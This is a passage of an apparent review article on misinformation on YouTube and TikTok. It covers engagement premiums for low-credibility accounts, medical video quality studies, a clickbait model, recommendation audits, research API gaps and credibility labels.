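Prevalence depends on both how many misleading posts people make and how well each one does, so SIMODS compares performance by account. It combines the 50 most-viewed relevant accounts for each platform and language with a list of credible and unreliable accounts that fact-checkers already knew. In the top 50, an account counted as low-credibility if it had shared at least two misleading posts, and as high-credibility if at least 95% of its posts were trustworthy. SIMODS compares politicians' accounts separately.

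The researchers then averaged the total likes, comments and shares per post per 1,000 followers. The misinformation premium is the figure for low-credibility accounts divided by the figure for high-credibility ones. On YouTube, low-credibility accounts had 8.0 interactions and high-credibility accounts 0.70, a premium of about 11. On TikTok, the figures were 27 and 12.7, a premium of about 2. The premiums on Instagram, Facebook and X were between about 4 and 10, and LinkedIn had no significant premium. The spring premiums were about 8 on YouTube and 2 on TikTok.

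Science Feedback's summary of its results, *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, presents the YouTube premium of 11 as a comparison between accounts of similar size. The project's own data do not support that, since the median credible account on YouTube had 500,000 subscribers and the median low-credibility account had 170,000. Dividing interactions by followers would correct for this difference only if interactions grew in proportion to followers, and they don't. Many followers of a large, old channel no longer watch it, while a small channel can have one video that reaches many people who don't subscribe.

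Science Feedback tested this by sorting the low-credibility accounts on each platform into four equal groups by follower count, then comparing each group with credible accounts in the same range. It excluded credible accounts that were larger than any low-credibility one. The table shows interactions per post per 1,000 followers, and the ratios are calculated from the published averages.

| Size group | YouTube: high-credibility | YouTube: low-credibility | Ratio | TikTok: high-credibility | TikTok: low-credibility | Ratio |
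|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 4.6 | 23.5 | 5.1 | 46.4 | 43.3 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1.2 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 25.6 | 26.3 | 1.0 |
| Third | 0.62 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| Largest | 0.24 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 20.0 | 2.2 |

Among credible YouTube accounts, the rate falls 19-fold from the group with the smallest accounts to the group with the largest. Account size therefore explains a good part of the headline figure of 11, but a premium of roughly 2.4 to 6.6 remains on YouTube. On TikTok, the premium disappears in three of the four size groups. The group where it remains covers accounts with 360,000 to 2.6 million followers, a range wide enough that differences in size could still affect the result.

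### Other explanations for the premium

Interaction counts can also exaggerate how many people a video reaches, because a false claim may provoke angry comments from an audience no larger than usual. Science Feedback could check this on YouTube, TikTok and X, where it had view counts. On YouTube, low-credibility accounts had about 11 times as many interactions per post per 1,000 followers as high-credibility accounts, and about five times as many views. The gap in interactions therefore came both from more views and from about twice as many interactions per view. On TikTok, both ratios were about two. The YouTube view ratio is probably lower among accounts of similar size, but Science Feedback did not publish view ratios by size group.

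The two groups also contain different kinds of account. High-credibility accounts are typically news organisations and other professional publishers, which may post many short items a day to people who follow them out of habit. Low-credibility accounts may be individuals with a devoted audience. Science Feedback did not adjust for how often an account posts, what it posts about or how loyal its followers are.

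A third set of accounts fitted neither category and often shared opinion. On TikTok, they had 38.2 interactions per post per 1,000 followers, more than the low-credibility accounts, and they also outperformed that group on X and Instagram. On these three platforms, professional news seems to be at a disadvantage against almost any more personal or opinionated account, whether or not that account misleads people. On YouTube, by contrast, the third set had 3.0 interactions, well above the credible accounts' 0.70 but well below the low-credibility accounts' 8.0.

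The way accounts entered the lists may also have added to the premium. A broadcaster can reach a top 50 by total views by posting a lot, whereas a small channel needs videos that do unusually well for its size. Fact-checkers are also more likely to know the unreliable accounts whose posts have already spread. Science Feedback found similar results with either list, which rules out a bias specific to one list but not one that both share.

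Science Feedback calls the premium an indicator of algorithmic amplification. The premium is consistent with amplification, but followers, search and links from other sites also bring viewers, and public counts don't separate these sources. Isolating the recommender's effect requires an audit of its recommendations.

Follower growth gives a rough check on whether YouTube shows misleading channels to many new people, since those channels might then be expected to gain subscribers faster. Between March 2025 and February 2026, low-credibility YouTube accounts grew by an average of 1.5% a month and high-credibility ones by 1.6%, which is not a significant difference. The differences on Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn were not significant either. Low-credibility accounts grew faster on X (1.4% against 0.4%), while high-credibility accounts grew faster on TikTok (4.3% against 1.6%). Science Feedback's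 summary omits the TikTok result. These figures don't settle the question, because people can watch many recommended videos from a channel without subscribing to it.

### Quality scores and views in medicine

Medical researchers have been comparing quality and popularity for longer, and they do it video by video. In a typical study, two or three specialists score the quality of the top search results for one disease or treatment, and the researchers correlate the scores with views, likes and comments. This method accounts for 142 of the 296 papers on misleading video that Li and colleagues surveyed.

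Three scoring systems are the most common. DISCERN has 15 main questions, each worth one to five points, about the reliability of a source and the quality of its information on treatments. The questions include whether a video gives its sources and describes the risks of each treatment. The JAMA criteria, which the *Journal of the American Medical Association* proposed in 1997, give one point each for identifying the author, citing references, disclosing sponsorship and showing dates. The Global Quality Score (GQS) is a single overall mark from one to five. None of them directly tests whether a video is accurate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and reliability of cancer- and tumor-related videos on YouTube*, point out that a high JAMA score does not establish accuracy. A short, correct clip can also score badly because it names no sources.

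The largest review of these studies, *Is YouTube a reliable source of health-related information?* (Osman, Mohamed and colleagues, 2022), found no general advantage for either good or bad videos. It covered 202 papers and about 22,300 YouTube videos, with a search that ended in August 2020. Nearly a third of the papers compared quality with some measure of popularity. Of these, 23 found no correlation between quality and views, 13 found that worse videos had more views, and 7 found that better videos did.

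This count gives little indication of the size of any effect, and Osman and colleagues did not combine the results in a meta-analysis. The median paper scored 94 videos. In a sample that small, a correlation weaker than about 0.2 will usually not be statistically significant, so some of the 23 papers with null results could have missed a modest relationship in either direction. Even so, the results do not support the idea that good medical videos generally outperform bad ones, and 13 negative results against seven positive ones are only weak evidence of the reverse.

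Later findings are just as mixed. *Misinformation About the Human Gut Microbiome in YouTube Videos* (2022) found no relationship between DISCERN scores and total views, daily views or likes. *Sarcopenia and Nutrition on YouTube* (2026), on videos about age-related muscle loss, found no meaningful link between views and any of its quality measures. In *Realfood and Cancer* (2023), which looked at videos recommending unprocessed food to cancer patients, videos with higher DISCERN scores had slightly more likes and comments, but GQS scores were unrelated to either.

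The result can depend on which quality score is used. *Content Quality of YouTube Videos About Pain Management After Cesarean Birth* (2023) found more comments on videos that covered the subject more fully (a correlation of 0.30) but fewer on videos with higher DISCERN scores (−0.40). *Investigating Topical Steroid Withdrawal Videos on TikTok* (2024) examined the top 100 videos about the reactions some people report after they stop using steroid creams. Higher scores on each of the three scoring systems were correlated with more views (0.32 to 0.47), but not with more likes or comments. The average GQS was only 1.71 out of 5, so the popular videos in this sample tended to be better than the others but still not good.

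Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 54 studies of cancer videos, describe a "quality–popularity paradox", in which some low-quality videos draw large audiences. They add that the studies did not directly evaluate YouTube's recommender. Most samples in this field come from search, which is only one way people find videos, and YouTube's ranking has already selected the top results. The studies therefore compare videos that have all had some success and leave out the many videos that nobody sees.

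These findings conflict with SIMODS less than they may seem to, because medical studies mostly use total views, which favor large channels, while SIMODS divides by followers. A misleading channel with a third of a credible channel's subscribers and three times its views per subscriber would get the same total views. The evidence suggests that misleading YouTube channels often do better than credible ones of the same size, but not that misleading videos usually get more views overall.

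### What creators earn

Misleading videos can be profitable even if they only perform as well as credible ones, because credible videos usually cost more to make. SIMODS tried to find out whether platforms share advertising income with unreliable accounts. No platform would release payment data, so the researchers checked the last ten videos of each YouTube channel that appeared to meet the audience thresholds for YouTube's Partner Program. They counted a channel as monetised if at least three of those videos showed advertisements.

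By this measure, YouTube was monetising 83 of 103 eligible low-credibility channels (81%) and 100 of 111 eligible high-credibility ones (90%). With samples of this size, the nine-point gap is borderline statistically significant. The spring figures were 76% and 79%. These results show that a record of misleading posts seldom stops YouTube from selling advertising on a channel. Advertisements on a channel's videos do not prove that YouTube pays the channel, or show how much. Misleading posts do not necessarily break YouTube's demonetisation rules, so the figures also do not show whether those rules work as written.

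### A model of clickbait and quality

Creators who know that a platform ranks by engagement can adapt their videos to it. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyse this as a game. Each creator makes one video and chooses how much quality (q) and how much gaming (g) to put into it. Gaming means any trick that raises engagement but makes the video worse for the viewer, such as a sensational thumbnail. In the simplest version of the model:

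engagement = q + g

creator's cost = q + γg

viewer's benefit = q − g/t + α

Here γ is the cost of gaming relative to quality. It is at least 0 and below 1, so raising engagement by gaming always costs less than raising it by quality. The viewer's tolerance for gaming is t, and α is the benefit of a video that took no effort. The platform discards any video with a negative benefit, because the viewer would leave, and shows the most engaging of the rest. The creator of that video receives a reward of 1, and all creators bear their own costs.

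Suppose that γ is 0.1, t is 2 and α is 0.1. The two videos below are invented to show how the incentives work.

| Video | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | Cost | Viewer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Sensational | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0 |

The sensational video wins, with twice the engagement, and costs about two-thirds as much to make, but the viewer gets no net benefit from it. If its creator removed the remaining quality, the viewer's benefit would turn negative and the viewer would leave. To raise gaming from 0.6 to 1.0, the creator would have to raise quality from 0.2 to 0.4.

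Immorlica and colleagues find that when viewers are all alike and gaming takes some effort or money, videos with more gaming are of at least as high quality as those with less, once creators have settled on their best strategies. Good videos then have clickbait titles too, because a careful creator who refuses to use them loses the recommendation.

They also prove that when viewers are alike and α is positive, viewers end up worse off than if the platform picked at random from the acceptable videos. If gaming is free, this is because competition drives creators to add tricks until the viewer's benefit is zero. Under random selection, neither tricks nor quality would improve a creator's chances, so creators would make no effort and the viewer would still get α. When viewers differ in their tolerance, either system can leave them better off.

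Immorlica and colleagues also find that making the ranking harder to game can lower the average quality of what people watch, because creators who still need tricks to compete have fewer resources left for quality. They conclude that publishing the ranking formula might help, since creators would no longer have to work out how to game it. When viewers differ enough, a platform that ranks by quality can get more engagement than one that ranks by engagement, because creators respond by making better videos, but the platform would first have to measure quality.

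There is little empirical support for this. Immorlica and colleagues used survey data in which 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets in their feeds. They measured gaming by the author's anger and quality by the number of likes. The two were positively but weakly correlated, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a form of engagement, so the result may show only that angry tweets attract likes.

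A more basic gap in the model as an account of misinformation is that it has no variable for truth. It also assumes that viewers judge their own benefit without error, and that each creator makes a single video and cares only about having it shown. Real creators can lose their reputations, and many doctors and journalists would not publish a false claim however well it performed.

The assumption about viewers' judgement matters most. It works well enough for a misleading thumbnail, but in the model, someone who cannot tell that a medical claim is false behaves like a viewer with almost unlimited tolerance. As t grows, the penalty g/t shrinks towards zero, and the creator no longer has to add quality to keep the viewer watching. Viewers may even mistake the false claim for quality. Dr. Navarro's white coat and diplomas would have cost very little to generate, and they gave a viewer who took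 them for real a reason to trust the video and keep watching.

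## What recommendation audits have found

To isolate the recommender's effect, researchers need to see its recommendations and estimate what viewers would have watched without them. In a recommendation audit, outsiders try to do one or both.

Some audits check whether recommended videos promote false claims, while others score how far the videos lean to the left or right. Scores for political slant are at best indirect evidence about misinformation, because a strongly partisan video can be accurate and a video promoting a fake cancer cure may have no politics in it.

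### Separating the recommender from the viewer

Researchers have used four main methods to study recommendations. They run sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate viewers and record what the platform recommends. They collect browsing data donated by volunteers, who let software log what they watch. They run counterfactual bots, which replay a real person's viewing history and then switch to following recommendations. They also run experiments in which they change the recommendations and see how people respond.

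| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | How recommendations differ between viewing histories | Whether people would click on them |
| Donated browsing data | What people watched and, if the software saves the page, what YouTube offered them | What they would have watched without recommendations |
| Counterfactual bots | Whether following recommendations leads to different videos from those a real person watched | How that person came to like those videos |
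| Experiments | How a change in recommendations affects choices and opinions | Effects that take longer than the experiment |

A recommender is responsible only for the difference between what people watch when they follow its suggestions and what they would have watched if they had ignored them. Suppose a bot follows YouTube's suggestions for 20 videos and ends up watching a lot of conspiracy theories. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) points out that a similar person who ignored every suggestion might have watched just as many. An ordinary sock puppet has no preferences of its own, so it can't show what that person would have watched, and browsing records contain only the path a person took.

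Technical choices also affect the results. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' tests, logging the bot in changed how recommendations followed its viewing history. Chandio, Pirwani Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, examined this and many other decisions and found that some change the recommendations an auditor sees. Two audits can therefore produce different results even if YouTube has changed nothing.

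### False claims on YouTube: the older audits

The main early audit of misinformation dates from mid-2019, so its numbers are out of date. Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020), in *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms*, tested whether a viewer's age, gender, location or watch history increased the misinformation YouTube showed them. A shorter paper, Juneja and Mitra (2020), *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content*, describes the design. Bots using more than 150 Google accounts collected 56,475 videos, 2,943 of them unique. The topics were 9/11 conspiracy theories, "chemtrails", the flat earth, faked moon landings and vaccines. The researchers judged whether each video promoted a false claim, debunked one or did neither.

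New accounts got much the same search results regardless of their stated age, their stated gender or where in the United States they searched from. The researchers then had accounts watch 20 popular videos on one subject, which either all promoted the false claim, all debunked it or were all neutral. On every subject except vaccines, accounts that had watched videos promoting the false claim were recommended more of them.

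The recommendations for vaccine videos showed the opposite pattern. Accounts that had watched anti-vaccine videos were recommended less misinformation than the other accounts, but got more of it in their search results. The search difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and the researchers ran many comparisons, so it could be due to chance. The evidence that watch history affected recommendations across all five subjects was stronger (p = 0.009 for the top five recommendations and 0.006 for the "up next" video).

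*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) repeated the test on the same subjects to see whether YouTube's policy changes had helped. The amount of misinformation in search results had not changed significantly, and watching videos that promoted misinformation did not lead to more of them in later searches. However, according to *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), the 2022 audit found that recommendations had got worse on some subjects, including vaccination.

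Results for elections were better. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* also reports its own audit of false claims about election fraud, carried out with volunteers. The audit found that YouTube's search results contained more videos opposing these claims than supporting them, especially when people searched for fraud in presidential elections. Results can differ between countries, however. Someone searching YouTube for COVID-19 topics from South Africa was likely to get significantly more misleading pages of results than someone searching from the United States. An audit of one subject in one country is therefore a poor guide to other subjects and countries.

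### Flat earth, vaccines and cooking on TikTok

More recent evidence on false claims comes from TikTok. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 automated accounts through American servers, 64 of them in September 2025. They used a language model, GPT-4.1, to classify whether each video matched the interest they had assigned to the account, based on the video's description and audio transcript. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two.

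In the most informative test, 32 accounts each first searched for and watched 25 videos on one side of one subject (the flat earth, vaccines, climate change or American politics). They then used the For You feed for up to about an hour a day over 15 days, responding to videos that matched their interest and to cooking videos, which served as a neutral comparison.

TikTok recommended some subjects far more than others. The eight accounts interested in politics received 5,117 political videos in total. The eight flat-earth accounts received 735 videos on their subject, the vaccine accounts 126 and the climate accounts six. Cooking videos gradually came to dominate the feeds of the flat-earth, vaccine and climate accounts. When another 32 accounts started with both cooking and a polarising subject, cooking dominated almost from the start, and a further 25 videos on the polarising subject after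 three days made little difference.

TikTok largely stopped recommending videos about vaccines and climate change, true ones as well as false. This happened even though half of the vaccine accounts had started with videos in favour of vaccination and half of the climate accounts with videos calling for climate action. The accounts that started with anti-vaccine videos received an average of only two vaccine videos over the 15 days. Those that started with flat-earth videos received many more on their subject, most of them supporting the theory.

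This would fit TikTok's practice of judging misinformation by its likely harm, since false beliefs about vaccines are more likely to cause deaths than false beliefs about the shape of the earth. But the audit can't show why the subjects faded. The accounts liked and bookmarked every cooking video they were shown, which signalled an interest in cooking, and cooking is popular anyway. Popularity alone probably doesn't explain the change, because the leading vaccine hashtags had about as many uses as the political ones.

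The smallest counts are the least certain. The language model identified vaccine videos with 95% accuracy in a test on 350 videos, and its errors on subject were all false positives. Most videos in the feed had nothing to do with vaccines, so even a low rate of false positives could account for a good part of the 126, which would make the real number even lower. TikTok may also treat new accounts differently from long-standing ones.

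### Browsing elsewhere

Google can collect data about people on other companies' websites, for instance through its analytics software, and its privacy policy allows it to use this data for recommendations. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) ask whether reading misleading articles elsewhere changes what YouTube recommends, in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation*. So far they have published a study design and one preliminary result.

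In one audit, a bot first watches a sports video on YouTube, because the home page recommends nothing to a new visitor, and the researchers record what YouTube then recommends. The bot then visits 20 news articles a day for five days and collects new recommendations after each day's reading. Some bots read articles the fact-checking site PolitiFact has tagged as misinformation, others read left-leaning or right-leaning news, and a control group reads nothing. The researchers run the test in Chrome, which allows tracking by default, and in Brave, which blocks it.

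They compared recommended videos with false claims by turning each text into a list of numbers and calculating the cosine similarity of the lists:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity score compares list a, which represents the video's title and transcript, with list b, which represents the claim. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. With 100 bots, the average similarity rose by 0.0134 in Chrome after the reading, with no such rise in Brave.

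That is a small change, and Chouaki and colleagues do not give a margin of error. A more basic problem is that videos debunking the claim that vaccines cause autism and videos promoting it can both score highly on the measure, because they use many of the same words. The result suggests that tracking may affect the subjects YouTube recommends, but it does not establish that the recommendations became less accurate. The researchers have not yet analysed political slant.

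### Political slant in YouTube's recommendations

Much of the best-known work on YouTube is about ideology. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 100 videos from one of five political groups, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds per video. The researchers estimated a video's slant from the Twitter users who had shared it, by counting the well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) that those users followed:

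slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

The score runs from −1 to +1. For very-left bots, the first video on the home page was also very left 58% of the time. For very-right bots, it was very right 65.5% of the time. Recommendations therefore tended to match the bots' watch history but were more mixed. A regression of recommended slant on watched slant gave a slope of 0.58 for the first video and 0.36 for the first eight. A slope of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean that the history made no difference.

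The bots then followed the "up next" suggestion through 20 videos. The videos became only slightly more extreme, whereas they should have become steadily more extreme if YouTube led people down a "rabbit hole". The average slant of the very-left videos that very-left bots watched went from −0.75 to −0.79, and that of the very-right videos that very-right bots watched went from 0.77 to 0.79. Very-right bots encountered 37% more very-right videos by the end, but there was no such increase in very-left videos for very-left bots.

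Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations of videos from 4,150 channels that appear on lists of politically "problematic" channels. These made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, after which the share fell. About 36% of the bots received at least one. The lists include conspiracy and QAnon channels, but also socialist and religious conservative ones, so the figures don't estimate how much misinformation was recommended. They also describe a viewer who always accepts the next suggestion, such as someone who falls asleep with autoplay on.

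YouTube's recommendations seemed to lean right in this audit. Bots that had watched equal amounts of far-left and far-right video got heavily right-leaning home pages. Pecher and colleagues found the opposite on TikTok, where four accounts interested in both sides of American politics received mostly left-leaning videos. That test ran for ten days in January 2026, the month TikTok's American app changed owners, and Pecher and colleagues suspect that events in the news influenced the results.

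### What real viewers watched

Sock puppets follow scripted instructions, so their clicks don't show what people would choose to watch. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) followed 1,181 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension between July and December 2020. The extension logged the pages they visited and saved copies of YouTube's video pages, so the researchers could see both what YouTube recommended and what people chose.

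The study covered two kinds of political channel, "alternative" (roughly, anti-"woke" commentary) and "extremist". About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel. 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% accounted for the same share on extremist channels. These viewers tended to have scored highly on hostile sexism in a survey two years earlier.

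People who subscribed to the channel they were watching, or to another of the same type, accounted for 93% of views of alternative channels and 85% of views of extremist ones. Many viewers arrived through links on other sites. Only 3% of participants who did not subscribe to any alternative or extremist channel watched a video from one after YouTube recommended it.

This fits the concern that Nyhan, a co-author of the study, had expressed about committed extremists who know what they want, but it doesn't rule out a role for the recommender. When someone watched a video from an alternative channel, 48% of the recommendations beside it were for other alternative videos. Subscribing to a channel is a choice, but it also prompts YouTube to recommend more from that channel. The study also can't show how people first found the channels they had subscribed to before it began.

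If the 3% figure held for American adults in general, it would mean several million people in about five months. Chen and colleagues call their results a lower bound and add that susceptible viewers may have been radicalised before YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019. In an account of the work from Dartmouth, they caution that their findings do not exonerate the platform.

### Bots that replay a real person's history

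Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to make the missing comparison. They took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022, and chose 125 for their main experiment. Only about 1% of the histories they sampled consisted mainly of far-right news, so they overrepresented these, choosing 93 far-right histories and 32 centrist ones.

For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One then continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations instead. One always took the top suggestion beside the video, another picked at random from the sidebar and the last picked at random from the home page. The researchers calculated:

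preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the bot's videos

A positive gap for someone on the far right means the person watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The gap was positive for all three kinds of bot. It was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right material in the viewing history. In the regression for the top suggestion, each far-right video in the first 60 added about 0.002 to 0.003 to the gap. Thirty of them would add 0.06 to 0.09, about one standard deviation of the partisanship scores. The researchers found similar results for far-left viewers.

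Another experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations respond when a viewer's habits change. Bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist viewer's videos. Far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90. They lasted longer on the home page when the bot had watched more far-right videos before switching.

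This is the strongest evidence that, on average, YouTube's recommendations moderated the viewing of partisan users in this period, but it has limits. The bots went through months' worth of viewing in two or three days, and the histories left out phones. The researchers gave every video from a channel the same partisan score. The "preference" in the formula also reflects more than a person's independent taste, because earlier recommendations may have led the person to some of the videos in the history and helped to form that taste. Most importantly, the experiment measured partisanship, not accuracy, so a bot that moved from far-right commentary to popular wellness videos would count as having moderated even if the wellness videos were full of false claims.

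### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

Outside researchers can't change YouTube's recommendations for a random group of users, so for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looks like YouTube and filled it with real videos and recommendations. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage.

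In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four suggestions, up to a total of five videos. A random half got balanced suggestions, with two on each side of the issue. The others got slanted suggestions, with three on the same side as the video they had just watched and one on the other.

The slant changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often under the slanted system, and conservatives chose those videos 12 points less often. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, only two groups shifted significantly, both in the third experiment. Conservatives shifted by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video shifted by 0.05. The fourth experiment showed people a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and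 found no difference in their opinions afterwards.

Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, which is long for this kind of experiment but short compared with years of daily use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed slow effects or effects on a small group of vulnerable people. They also avoided vaccine scepticism because promoting it would have raised serious ethical problems. People may hold firm views on gun control that half an hour of video won't change, yet know very little about a new treatment and believe the first confident account they see. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how misleading health videos affect viewers.

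### The algorithm or the audience

The argument that YouTube's algorithm radicalises people became widely known in 2018, when the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that its recommendations became increasingly extreme. In her examples, videos of political rallies led to white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to ones about ultramarathons. Some researchers still stress the recommender's role. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* concluded from the available studies that the system can lead viewers to problematic videos. Others, including Hosseinmardi and colleagues, think that people mostly find what they already want and that popular accounts of manipulation are exaggerated.

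The two sides disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Haroon and colleagues compared bots with different histories and found that right-wing bots got more right-wing recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with what right-wing people went on to watch and found that the recommendations were milder. Both findings are consistent with a slope of 0.58, which means that recommendations lean the same way as a viewer's history, but less strongly.

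Timing explains some of the remaining disagreement. Tufekci wrote before YouTube changed its recommendation system in 2019, and other researchers have tried to measure the effects of those changes with before-and-after studies. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that their findings apply only to the later system, and nobody can now rerun their experiment on the earlier one.

For political content since 2019, the evidence favours demand as the main explanation. Chen and colleagues observed real people, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots, and they reached similar conclusions. But YouTube's recommendations do not always follow demand. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) found that accounts that had watched a series of Kyrgyz-language cartoons tended to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new accounts did, so a preference that is clear to a human observer may have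 little effect on the ranking.

If advertising income encourages people to make more conspiracy videos, viewers who want them will have more to choose from. None of these audits measures that effect, because each takes the existing library of videos as given.

The evidence that demand drives viewing is much weaker for misinformation. Neither the counterfactual bots nor the experiments with altered recommendations checked whether videos were true, and the audits that did only compared different viewing histories. Those audits show that watching false videos can bring more false recommendations, but not whether viewers would have found as many on their own. For the same reason, no one can yet say how much of the misinformation premium that SIMODS found on YouTube comes from recommendations. Researchers could find out by running counterfactual bots on the histories of people who watch a lot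 of health misinformation and having fact-checkers rate the videos.

### Missing data

Many studies start by searching for videos on a subject through YouTube's API, which lets software request data. In *Forgetful by Design?*, Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025) tested the API's search function by running 11 queries every week for six months in 2024. For busy subjects such as the war in Ukraine, a search returned about 450 videos a day for the most recent 20 days, about 130 a day for the 40 days before that, and 20 or fewer for anything older. Most, if not all, of the missing videos were still on YouTube.

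Searches for videos about the June 2024 European Parliament elections show how this can affect a study. Rieder and colleagues searched five times for videos published in the month before the vote, using the API's default ranking. The last column counts only videos whose title, description or tags matched the subject.

| Date of search | Videos returned | Videos on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | 8,354 | 2,105 |
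| 15 July | 3,035 | 1,246 |
| 19 August | 635 | 500 |
| 23 September | 621 | 491 |
| 28 October | 610 | 485 |

Even among the ten most-viewed videos in the first search, only five still appeared from August onwards. Ranking by date reduced the losses and nearly eliminated them for some less busy subjects, but it also found fewer relevant videos to start with. A researcher who begins counting false election videos in September could therefore conclude that there had been few.

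Repeating a search does not reliably produce the same videos. *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025) compared sets of results with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of videos two sets share by the number of different videos in both. For most subjects, the index fell as low as about 0.3 after three months, which means that two sets of equal size would share about 46% of their videos. Deletions could not explain the change, because later searches also turned up old videos that earlier ones had missed.

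Audits that use bots or browser extensions are less affected by this, since they record recommendations directly and need the API only for details of videos they have already identified. But in 2023, YouTube removed an API feature that listed related videos, which had given researchers a partial view of the recommender. The API also doesn't provide transcripts, identify Shorts or show why a video is no longer available.

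Some researchers avoid YouTube's API. *TubeCensus* uses old copies of YouTube pages from the Internet Archive to track channels and their subscriber numbers, and it includes the creators of at least 30% of YouTube's content. The dataset helps answer questions about channels, but it does not record what YouTube recommended to anyone.

TikTok's research interface returns incomplete data. In May 2025, the non-profit AI Forensics took creators from the German For You feed and requested ten recent videos by each. The interface returned all ten for only 69.3% of the creators and no videos from accounts registered in Canada, according to *TikTok's Research API* (2025). Researchers can collect some of the missing data with bots, although TikTok's terms of service forbid bots. Pecher and colleagues relied on the European Union's Digital Services Act, which they say permits breaching those terms for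 research into systemic risks.

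## Credibility labels and how viewers respond to them

A credibility label is any notice shown with a video about its source, accuracy, topic or use of AI. Platforms use these labels to influence how viewers respond to a video. Since a label does not by itself change a video's rank, any benefit depends on the viewer's reaction. The viewer may believe the video less, decide not to share it, stop watching or lose trust in its maker. A label can change one of these responses without affecting the others.

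| Label | Trigger | Where it appears | What it tells the viewer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic panel (YouTube) | A subject prone to misinformation | Top of search results or under the video | Basic facts about the subject, with a link | Still in use in October 2026 |
| Publisher label (YouTube) | A news channel receives government or public money | Under the video | Who funds the channel | In use since 2018; missing in some languages in 2025 |
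| Health-source label (YouTube) | The channel belongs to a licensed doctor or a national health authority | With the channel's videos | The source's credentials | Present in every interface language in April 2025 |
| Fact-check panel (YouTube) | A search for a claim that fact-checkers have examined | Search results | The fact-checkers' findings | Present in a 2023 audit |
| "Unverified" notice (TikTok) | Fact-checkers cannot confirm a claim | On the video, and again when someone tries to share it | Nobody has verified the content | Introduced in 2021 |
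| Viewer-written note (both) | Contributors write a note and others rate it as helpful | With the video | A correction or missing context | American trials began in 2024 (YouTube) and 2025 (TikTok) |
| AI label (both) | The creator's disclosure, data in the file or the platform's own detection | On the video or in its description | AI made or altered the content | YouTube made it more prominent in 2026 |

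### Topic panels on YouTube

YouTube announced its topic panels in March 2018, a month after a mass shooting at a school in Parkland, Florida. Videos on the platform had claimed that the survivors were "crisis actors". According to YouTube's help page *Topical context in information panel*, the panels draw on independent sources and appear regardless of the opinions in a video. A film arguing that the moon landings were fake therefore gets the same panel as one that debunks the idea. Viewers can dismiss the panel for a topic, and YouTube then stops showing it to them. Committed believers in a conspiracy theory probably have the most reason to dismiss it.

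Many YouTube searches on conspiracy theories bring up no panel. In *YouTube and Conspiracy Theories*, Godinez and Mustafaraj (2024) collected 620 phrases that 309 Americans had used or would use to look up such theories. Computers in 14 locations then searched for every phrase on 16 dates between March and July 2023. Panels appeared on 16.63% of the 138,880 results pages, and most of these were topic panels. Only 114 of the phrases ever triggered one. The wording of a search affected whether a panel appeared, since words in the phrase matched words in the panel, but a matching word did not guarantee a panel. Some searches brought up no panel because people came up with such a range of theories that YouTube could hardly prepare a panel for each.

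Science Feedback's *Use of information panels on YouTube videos containing misinformation* provides a more direct test, starting from 3,547 videos that fact-checkers had already judged misleading. Of these, 940 were still online in October 2023. YouTube had placed a panel on 350 of the 940 (37%), which together had only 15% of their combined views. The videos without a panel had larger audiences, averaging about 1.6 million views each, compared with roughly 470,000 for those with one.

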